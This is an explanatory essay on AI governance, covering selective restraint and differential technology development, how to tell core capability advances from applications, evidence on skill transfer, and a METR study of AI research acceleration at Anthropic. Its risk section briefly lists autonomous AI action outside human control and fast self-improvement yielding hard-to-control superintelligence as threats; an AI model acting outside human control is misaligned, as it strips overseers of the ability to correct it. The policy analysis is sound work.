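# Which AI capabilities to build, delay or withhold

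## The choice between building, delaying and withholding

Selective restraint in artificial intelligence is the position that a small part of AI work carries far more risk than the rest, and that developers or governments should slow or stop that part while other AI products go ahead. This part is mostly the improvement of the most capable general models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. It excludes, for example, a program that looks for tumours in X-ray images. Some researchers, company heads and legislators hold versions of this position, but they disagree about how large the risky part is and how firmly to restrain it.

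A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or running machine-learning experiments. A developer can build a capability, delay it or withhold it. These verbs are imprecise because a capability develops gradually and someone could stop it at several points.

### From training to product

Most of today's AI products rest on a foundation model, a large model that has learned from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The first and largest phase of making one is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Developers don't program in a list of skills. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes the process in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) as building a large computer, using it to pretrain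 a model, then applying other methods to draw out what the model can do.

OpenAI tracks pretraining with log-perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p* over a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 (the basis of the first ChatGPT) scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a later model about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37 to about 47 per cent. Over the same period, the models went from fluent conversation to groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. This makes it hard to choose which capabilities to build, because pretraining produces them together.

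Pretraining is followed by elicitation, which includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and prompting (written instructions). The word "elicitation" suggests that the model already had the ability, which is roughly Pachocki's view. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a slightly different account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful and honest. Pachocki grants that reasoning in written steps makes models much more capable without improving the pretraining score, and that the line between the phases can blur. So if a developer stopped pretraining larger models, its models could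 still become more capable.

The last step is the application, a product that puts AI to a particular use without raising general capability. A company places the model behind an interface, connects it to tools and data, and filters its inputs and outputs. The same model can be used in a tutoring program and a coding assistant. Some applications don't use a foundation model; a program for reading scans may have been trained only on scans.

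### Six stages and three choices

A capability at the frontier usually moves through these stages, and more people can use it at each one:

1. Research. Someone works out a method or a design. No model has the capability yet.
2. Training. The developer runs pretraining and then elicitation, and the capability now exists in a file of weights, the numbers that make up the model.
3. Internal use. The developer's own staff work with the model, sometimes to build the next one.
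4. Limited access. Chosen outsiders, such as security firms or government testers, get to use it.
5. General release. Anyone can use the model as a service. The developer keeps the weights and can still change the model or switch it off.
6. Open weights. The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot call them back.

Building a capability means letting it move to the next stage as soon as it is ready. Delaying it means building or releasing it later, on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Withholding it means not building it, or not releasing it, with no date set. These choices are clear only when the stage is named, because a company can build a capability for internal use and withhold it from everyone else.

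In 2026, Anthropic delayed work, or promised to, at three stages of development. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, and held back its Mythos model from February to June. These details come from *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay hostile to the company, which objects that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original date for the training run. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to the early stages than to the late ones, because customers notice when a product fails to appear but few people can see that a training run has not begun.

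### Where the idea came from

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, identifies the followers of Mo Zi as forerunners of the idea. During China's Warring States period, they spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggressive war impractical. The modern version dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reproduces the paper's key passage and comments on it paragraph by paragraph.

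Bostrom thought that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, and that a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult. A leaky ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He called this differential technological development. In biology, it meant advancing vaccines and diagnostics and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

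Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He points out that house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also finds it odd that Bostrom's 2002 text lists superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, on the ground that it would help with the other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would list it there today.

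In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that even if every important technology is eventually developed, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He was responding to the objection that somebody will build the technology anyway, and he added that researchers almost never raise this objection when a government proposes to increase their funding. *Differential technological development*, an online summary of the idea, collects these passages.

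For twenty years the idea circulated mostly within a small community. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recast it in *Differential technology development* as a principle for people who fund and regulate research. They modeled it on climate policy, in which governments promote low-emission technologies to limit the harm caused by others. They proposed delaying or halting technologies that raise a given risk and advancing three kinds that lower it. These are defensive technologies, substitutes that do the same job with less danger, and safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less harmful, as carbon capture does for a power plant. The approach works only where someone can both foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, which they found "sometimes viable". They offered it as one of several ways to think about such decisions.

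The best-known attempt to apply this kind of thinking to AI is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023. The letter, which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for research to turn towards making existing systems safer and more accurate, and expressly did not ask for a "pause on AI development in general", though many people read it that way. Nine days later the institute repeated the point in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, adding that products already on the market could stay there. The pause did not happen. In September 2025 the institute published a stronger statement, which asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build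 it safely, and strong public support. This is formally a delay, because it states conditions for lifting the prohibition, but it amounts to withholding if the consensus never comes.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He was asking for limits on his own company as well as its competitors.

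### The thesis and its premises

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, by the research organisation Forethought, states the thesis most clearly. Some AI capabilities pose major risks, some, such as cancer screening, are broadly good for society, and some, such as forecasting, help people to cope with the dangerous ones. A sensible policy would limit the first group, permit the second and encourage the third. Forethought worries most about AI that can do AI research, because fully automating that research could make progress extremely fast, and next about technologies such as engineered pathogens. Only a handful of companies can afford the training runs for such systems, and they could still earn large profits from everything else. If this is right, a narrow limit could remove much of the risk while sacrificing only a small part of what a broad limit would.

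In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that safety research takes time. If each generation of AI arrives before anyone has learned to make it safe, he says, at some point an unsafe one will be powerful enough to do irreversible damage. He wants societies at least to be able to slow AI development, even if they never need to slow it much. He also concedes that restraint can backfire, for instance by concentrating power over AI in a few hands or by letting authoritarian states gain ground.

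The thesis assumes that people can identify the risky part, separate it from the rest, and make a limit on it hold. A made-up example shows how these premises interact. Suppose the limited capabilities account for 90 per cent of the total risk and 10 per cent of the total benefit, and the limit stops 80 per cent of the work it is aimed at but also accidentally blocks another 5 per cent of the benefit. Then it removes 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the risk and gives up at most 15 per cent of the benefit. If it stops only 30 per cent of the work, it removes 27 per cent of the risk. This calculation assumes that risk falls in proportion to the work stopped. Where one breach is enough for catastrophe, as with Bostrom's self-replicating weapon, a limit that stops 80 per cent of the work may do little more than delay the catastrophe.

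Identification is harder than the cancer-screening example suggests. Nielsen mentions missile shields, which might make a country feel freer to strike first even though they seem purely defensive. Engineered pathogens are an easier case, on which most people could probably agree. But Pachocki expects further powerful capabilities as pretraining improves, and says he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

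Capabilities are hard to separate when the same training produces them together. If general training teaches a model both to tutor students and to run AI experiments, a developer may have to accept both abilities or give up both. Forethought sees a related weakness in its own proposal, because someone could fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

Past attempts to restrain technologies offer some evidence about whether a limit can hold. Sandberg looked at cases from margarine to nuclear weapons and found that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides and enforces. No ban was completely effective. Frontier AI does need such infrastructure, and Carlsmith counts its dependence on a very specific chip supply chain as real leverage. But a great many companies and governments want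 frontier AI, which makes a limit less likely to hold.

Critics object to the thesis from both sides. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and notes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If such cures depend on frontier models and not on narrow medical systems, slowing the frontier would delay them, and "a small part of the cost" is an underestimate. On the other side, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that only many years of slowdown would make the risk very small, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

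### Three invented projects

The three projects below and their figures are invented. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP.

- Project A is a breast-cancer screening system. It learns from labelled mammograms, marks suspicious areas for a radiologist and can do nothing else. Training takes about 10²⁰ FLOP.
- Project B is a large model that learns only from biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences. It cannot hold a conversation or write software. It might help a laboratory to design a vaccine, and the same knowledge might help someone to design a pathogen. Training takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
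- Project C is a frontier company's next general model for coding and research. The company wants its own staff to use the model on AI research before customers get it. Training takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

C needs 600,000 times as much compute as A and a little over three times as much as B. C's size is realistic, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Compute clearly distinguishes A from B and C, but it is a poor guide to whether B or C is more dangerous.

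Under Forethought's thesis, A should go ahead. B is harder because the worrying skill and the useful one may be the same. With C, the company has a choice at nearly every stage. It could delay the training run, or train the model and keep it from the company's own AI researchers for a while. It could offer the model to a few outside testers first, or sell it to everyone as a service and never publish the weights.

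## How to tell a core advance from an application

A targeted limit needs a way to sort projects even when they are less obvious cases than a mammogram reader or a frontier model. A core advance raises the general capability of foundation models, while an application leaves it unchanged. Because a project's effect on that capability may appear only after the work is finished, most attempts to distinguish the two rely instead on a visible feature, such as the phase of production or the autonomy of the finished system.

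### Drawing the line by phase

The end of pretraining is a poor place to divide core work from applications. A rule that drew the line there would count too much as core, because project B also goes through pretraining and produces a model that can't hold a conversation. It would also miss a lot of core work, because work after pretraining has moved the frontier. The rule could be derived from the split between pretraining and elicitation in Pachocki's essay for OpenAI, although Pachocki doesn't propose it, and it has some practical appeal because few companies can afford frontier pretraining.

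Reasoning models are the clearest example. GPT-4 could already make good use of reasoning in written steps, and Pachocki says this led OpenAI to train models specifically to reason this way. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the gain on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4o, which had no such training, earned a rating of 808, at the 11th percentile of competitors. OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, reached 1673, at the 89th percentile.

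*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure gains of this kind. It defines the compute-equivalent gain of a method applied after training as *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train the model and *C′* is an estimate of the compute that would have produced the same score without the method. Most of the methods surveyed had gains above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. One of them, Toolformer, taught a small model to call tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The model then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts and arithmetic.

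Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. They also warned that an improvement equivalent to 20 times the training compute on one benchmark is worth less than actually training with 20 times the compute, because extra training tends to help with everything, while a tool like a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

More recent figures are mostly scores or trends, which makes them hard to compare with the 2023 estimates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of progress. On three of them, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answer. The fourth, which allowed models only five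 attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI can't say how much of the change came from reinforcement learning, because developers began using more computation for each answer at about the same time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, is more sceptical and thinks the speed-up in two of the measures could be a shared artefact of how they are built.

Even on the sceptical reading, o1's rating was twice GPT-4o's. It also matters little for policy whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or only reveals an existing one, because either way people can't use the ability until someone has done the training.

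### Drawing the line by layer

Another approach classifies work by which part of the product it involves. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguish a model from a compound AI system. A compound system contains at least one model plus components that handle data in ways the model did not learn in training. Such a component could be a search engine that fetches documents for the model, a program that asks the model the same question many times and takes a vote, or even a template that rewrites the user's question. Under this approach, work on models would be core and work on systems would be application.

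Core advances are hard to tell from applications because ideas move from systems into models, which is Schiestle and Imbrie's main point. AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind announced in 2016, was a compound system with one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. DeepMind then merged the two networks in AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and beat AlphaGo 100 to 0. It overtook its predecessors after 72 hours of training on 4 specialised chips, whereas AlphaGo had needed months and 48 chips. Reasoning in written steps also began as system work, as a prompting technique, and OpenAI later trained it into o1.

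Schiestle and Imbrie welcome this flow of ideas because it lets small companies and universities contribute to the frontier, and they want governments to support it. For anyone trying to slow the frontier, it means that a rule covering only models would not restrict one of the frontier's sources of ideas.

### Drawing the line by breadth and autonomy

Breadth of use is the most intuitive criterion. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes narrow AI as trained for one task or a small family of tasks and needing retraining to do anything else. General-purpose AI can also do tasks it wasn't trained for. This criterion easily classifies project A correctly.

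But breadth of use and breadth of ability can differ. A chat window that every office in the country uses may add nothing to the abilities of the model behind it, while a training method known to ten people may improve every later model. The training objective is no better a guide to breadth of ability. Aguirre argues that predicting text well takes many different abilities, and so rejects some people's claim that language models are narrow because they are trained to predict text.

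Aguirre bases his own distinction on a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting without a person's direction), generality (the range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of the three. He calls these Tool AI. He objects to systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts, and wants nobody to build them until people know how to do so safely.

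This comes closer than the other criteria to what people fear, but it describes finished systems, and a better pretraining algorithm has no autonomy. Autonomy is also the easiest of the three to add afterwards. Aguirre notes that software wrapped around a language model can turn it into an agent, and he estimated a 90 per cent chance that human-level agency would come from combining existing models with known techniques. If he is right, a developer could stay just outside the forbidden combination and let a customer add the autonomy.

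### Four questions

Each of these criteria looks at a single feature of the work at a single moment. It seems better to ask about effects, including effects that run through other people:

1. Does the work raise scores across unrelated tasks?
2. Can others reuse it to build stronger models?
3. Does it help AI research itself?
4. Could a third party easily extend it?

A clear yes to any of the first three questions makes the work a core advance. The question about scores is closest to the definition. Reuse matters because a method or a set of training data can raise general capability without being able to do anything by itself. The question about AI research covers narrow tools with general effects, such as a program that only speeds up the chip calculations used in training. Nearly everything, including e-mail, helps AI research a little, so the answer should be yes only if the effect is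 large enough to notice in the next model. People will disagree about how large that is.

If a competent outsider could extend the product quickly and cheaply, the other questions need asking again about the extended version. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) shows why. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write many solutions to each problem. They grouped the solutions that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted the best. This brought the model to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school pupils. For similar reasons, Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, with precautions that start below the level of ability that anyone considers dangerous.

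Asking about unrelated tasks assumes that some tasks are unrelated, and benchmark results give some reason to doubt this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 entries on a public leaderboard from July 2026, all with scores on its twelve main benchmarks, which ranged from academic knowledge to simulated professional work. (An entry is a model at a particular setting, so some models appear more than once.) Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, and found that the first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance the benchmarks shared. When he left out each of the four professional benchmarks in turn, a simple average of the others explained 77 per cent of the variation in the one left out. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026)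 similarly reports that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

Part of this common factor may simply reflect improvement over time, since newer models are better at most things. When Zhu removed the time trend, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 per cent, though he had too few entries to rule out a true fall of zero. There are also signs that models are becoming more specialised. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used four benchmarks and found that the share explained by one component peaked at 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024, then dropped to 64 per cent once reasoning models arrived. The 64 per cent figure is weak evidence because it rests on only four models.

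More importantly, a correlation across models does not show that training for one task improves performance on another. Pupils at well-funded schools may do better in both French and physics, but French lessons don't teach physics. Nearly all the models on these leaderboards came from companies trying to improve everything at once. To answer the question about scores, an evaluator should therefore compare the same model before and after the work, on tasks the work did not aim at. The evaluator shouldn't expect a precise figure because, as Lewis points out, benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but equal differences in score need not mean equal differences in ability.

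### Whether specialised systems stay specialised

Some supporters of a narrow pause argue that AI ability is very uneven, that it depends on which data and practice tasks the developer paid for, and that skills transfer weakly from one field to another. On this view, a company could put the whole compute and data budget of a frontier model into biology and get a model perhaps 10 to 100 times better at biology that still couldn't do AI research. The multiple is a guess, but the claim about transfer is easier to test because researchers have trained models on one subject and tested them on others.

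The results are mixed:

- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) supports weak transfer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved results on unfamiliar mathematics problems, barely changed programming and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.
- *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) is a little more favourable to transfer. In two small models, mathematics training kept or slightly improved the scores for general reasoning and programming.
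- In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), gains carried over between mathematics and programming but not to less structured fields.
- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six subjects. Mathematics, programming and science gained from training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and work with tables gained mainly from their own.
- The training method matters too. According to *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), models that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning carried much more of it over to other tasks than models that learned by imitating worked examples, which often got worse at other things.

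Skills seem to spread to neighbouring subjects and not much further, so a narrow limit on biology or law should be more feasible. Stopping AI research while allowing mathematics and programming would probably be harder, because AI research consists largely of both.

But these experiments all began with a general model, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* attributes the good transfer in mathematics, programming and science to knowledge the model already had. A "specialised" model can be either one that learned only from biological data, which has no general ability, or a general model with extra biology training, which may keep most of its earlier knowledge.

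Comparing specialised and general systems on the same problems gives another kind of evidence. In 2024 OpenAI specialised o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) by continuing its reinforcement learning on programming problems and adding a hand-designed selection procedure. The procedure generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem and chose up to 50 to submit. The system scored 213 points out of 600 in the live contest. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a more general successor, without the hand-designed procedure. With the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. The specialised system's Codeforces rating was 2214, and o3's was 2724. o3 also had much more reinforcement learning and newer training data, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that specialising an old model may gain less than waiting for the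 next general one.

By 2026 specialised models looked stronger. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), also from NVIDIA, trained a small general model on 1.2 million worked solutions to programming problems and then used reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the model initially scored 21.7 per cent of the available points on the 2025 IOI problems. This rose to 46.7 per cent after training on the worked solutions and 48.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. An unspecialised model from the same family with 18 times as many parameters scored 45.5 per cent, but GLM-5.2, a strong general model, scored 66 per cent.

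For the live 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues specialised the larger model instead. They added a procedure that wrote many solutions, submitted ten, and used the scores to try again, up to five times. The system earned 535.4 points, and the best human contestant earned 498.27. But the specialised model's training solutions came from GLM-5.2, a general model. With one attempt per problem, it still did worse than GLM-5.2 on the 2025 problems, scoring 59.4 per cent before a compression step lowered its score by several more points.

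The case for general models is clearer in mathematics. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, tested systems that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. LEAP is an agent framework, meaning software that plans and directs a model's work. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from Google, without further training. It first prompts the model for a direct proof. If that fails, it prompts the model to split the theorem into smaller statements, uses Lean to check that the theorem would follow from them, and uses a model to judge whether they are easier to prove. It then tries to prove each statement in the same way and keeps every proved statement for reuse.

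Given 128 attempts at each of 60 olympiad-style problems, Gemini alone proved 20 per cent of the easier half and 3.3 per cent of the harder half. Inside LEAP, it proved 83.3 per cent of the easier half and 56.7 per cent of the harder half, or 70 per cent overall. Specialised proof models proved 5 per cent, and Aristotle, which has its own specialised proving components, proved 48 per cent.

The nearest figure to compare with the guess of a 10 to 100-fold gain is the 18-fold reduction in model size that Ficek and colleagues achieved, which falls inside the range. But a reduction in size doesn't measure a gain in ability, and contest programming is unusually well suited to specialisation, because practice problems are plentiful and a computer marks them at once. In biology, checking an answer often requires slower laboratory work. A biology model could still be very useful under a limit on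 general models, but these results don't support counting on a 100-fold gain.

Kung and colleagues also give evidence that a specialised system may not stay specialised, because someone can make a narrow model part of a more able system without changing the model. Neither Gemini alone nor the specialised model Goedel-Prover solved any of the twelve problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. Hilbert, a framework that combines the two, solved four.

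### Applying the test

| Work | Raises scores across unrelated tasks? | Others can build stronger models with it? | Helps AI research? | Easy to extend? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | No | No | No | Only to other scans | Application |
| Project B | No | Only biology models | No | Yes, if the weights are open | Application |
| Project C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Core advance |
| Agent framework for proofs | No | Perhaps | Little | Yes | Application, for now |
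| Agent framework for any long task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Core advance |
| New reinforcement-learning method | Often unknown at first | Yes | Probably | Yes | Core advance |

Project A would be harder to classify only if its developers invented a new way of training networks to make it work. The scanner would still be an application, but the published training method might be a core advance.

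Project B is an application because it does nothing for general capability, but that doesn't make it safe. A model that helps to design pathogens could do great harm without advancing general AI. If the company published B's weights, an outsider could also train it further on pathogens or connect it to a general model that plans experiments. The combination would be more dangerous than B alone, and the company couldn't recall the weights.

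For project C, the answer to every question is yes, in one case because its own staff would use it for AI research. If the company sells access, competitors could also train on its outputs, much as NVIDIA did with GLM-5.2.

Agent frameworks are hard to classify because they leave the underlying model unchanged, so a rule based on pretraining or on layers would count all of them as applications. LEAP on its own looks like an application because it only writes Lean proofs, but its procedure of splitting a task, checking the parts and keeping what works could suit other work that can be checked automatically, including programming. A framework that does this for any long computer task would make the same model better at many unrelated jobs, including AI research, and for practical purposes that is a core advance. Its successful runs could also become training data for the next model, which is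 the path from system to model that Schiestle and Imbrie describe. A developer who wants to build only an application could restrict the framework to one kind of task, though this only helps if customers can't easily remove the restriction.

Whether a new reinforcement-learning method is a core advance depends on whether it can be reused for other tasks. It may look narrow because its inventors usually demonstrate it on one subject. Ficek and colleagues trained their small model with GRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that do better than the rest of the group. Other researchers had introduced GRPO two years earlier in a paper on mathematics. Anyone who reads such a paper can apply the method to any task with a checkable answer, and to stronger models than the inventors had.

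The inventors may not know at the start whether their method is that general. They could find out with fairly little compute by training a small model on one subject and testing it on several others, as in the transfer experiments, and then repeating the training on a second subject. The result might not hold for larger models, so small-scale evidence that the method is narrow should count for less than evidence that it is general. A company that applies an established method such as GRPO to its own tax-law questions is probably building an application, even though inventing GRPO was a core advance.

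## Which capabilities are judged too risky to build now

A developer also needs to decide which capabilities are too risky to build for now, because sorting projects into core advances and applications doesn't identify the dangerous ones, as the biology model in project B shows. The usual candidates are automated AI research, help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous action outside human control.

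### What puts a capability on the list

There is no agreed test, but most arguments for restraint appeal to some of these criteria:

- Scale of harm: how many people a single misuse or failure could hurt.
- Irreversibility: whether anyone could undo the damage, or at least stop it once it had begun.
- Ease of spread: how quickly others could get the capability, for example by copying a model's weights or reading a paper.
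- Weakness of defences: whether attackers gain more from the capability than defenders do.
- Effect on pace: whether the capability makes other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

A capability can do badly on one or two of these criteria and still not belong on the list. The ability to write junk mail spreads easily and filters stop only some of the mail, but the damage is small and people usually recover, so hardly anyone wants to stop building models that write fluent e-mail. The case for restraint is good only when the harm would be very large and there is some reason to think people couldn't prevent or repair it.

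The main alternative to restraint is to build defences. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider investing heavily in defensive technology to keep it ahead of attack. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default. They are pessimistic about this approach because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. If that is right, giving attackers and defenders the same capability at the same time would still make the world less safe.

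The effect on pace is an odd criterion because a capability can meet it without directly hurting anyone. It is also the main reason automated AI research is on the list.

### Why automated AI research comes first

Automated AI research means using AI systems to design and train better AI systems. Forethought, which worries about this capability most, includes chip design in it. Forethought argues that once AI systems can do all of the research, each improvement speeds up work on the next, and progress probably becomes super-exponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

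Forethought traces most of the large dangers of AI to that speed. Developers could move quickly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence that might be very hard to control. Governments would have to deal with a rush of new technologies while human thinking got no faster. Power could also become very concentrated, because a small lead over rivals could grow into a decisive one. If Forethought is right, slowing automated AI research would also give people more time to prepare for pathogens, hacking and any other dangerous capabilities of later models.

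Automating research may not lead to runaway progress, because research tends to get harder as a field uses up its easy ideas.

### The feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a company takes 12 months to build its next generation of AI, where each generation is an equal step up in ability. Suppose also that each generation makes the company's research 1.5 times as fast, but takes *d* times as much research work to build as the one before. The *n*th generation then takes 12 × (*d*/1.5)ⁿ⁻¹ months. These figures are invented.

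| Work needed, compared with the previous generation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same (*d* = 1) | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 31 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Twice as much | 12 | 16 | 21.3 | 28.4 | 37.9 | 116 |

If the work stays the same for each generation, the times shrink so fast that, in theory, an infinite number of generations fits into 36 months. Some limit would stop this before then, but a great deal could happen first. If the work doubles each time, diminishing returns stop the loop, and each generation takes longer than the last even though AI keeps making the researchers faster. The outcome depends on whether *d* is above or below 1.5, and nobody knows the real value of either number.

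Research needs chips as well as ideas. Suppose that 4 of the 12 months each generation takes are spent on experiments and training runs that AI can't shorten. Then no generation can take less than 4 months, however good the AI researchers get, so progress levels off at three times its original speed even if the work never gets harder.

For this reason, figures on how much faster staff work are weaker evidence of faster progress than they seem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that a single researcher gets more than twice as much done. Some of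 his colleagues disagree. Even if each researcher did get twice as much done, a company short of chips would progress less than twice as fast.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

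METR concluded that, on tasks with a clear goal, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis, and others gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

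Outsiders who track only released models will tend to see an acceleration late. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined the public evidence and found it too early to tell whether one had begun. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model later reported a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that nobody outside the company can use, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

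The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not one of them. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and 80 per cent of the increase came from AI, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old rate, which is METR's low figure, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times.

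People were still in charge of the research. METR understood that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, chips and data that might slow progress within the next 12 months and found no convincing evidence of any. It is not confident in this finding because its view changed several times as more data came in.

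Readers can't check the most important parts of the study. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. His argument is reasonable for anyone who fears the speed-up, though it also suits the company's commercial interests.

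The measurements also have problems. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually fast on those tasks. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. However, some growth rates may have risen again recently, and METR may have given that too little weight.

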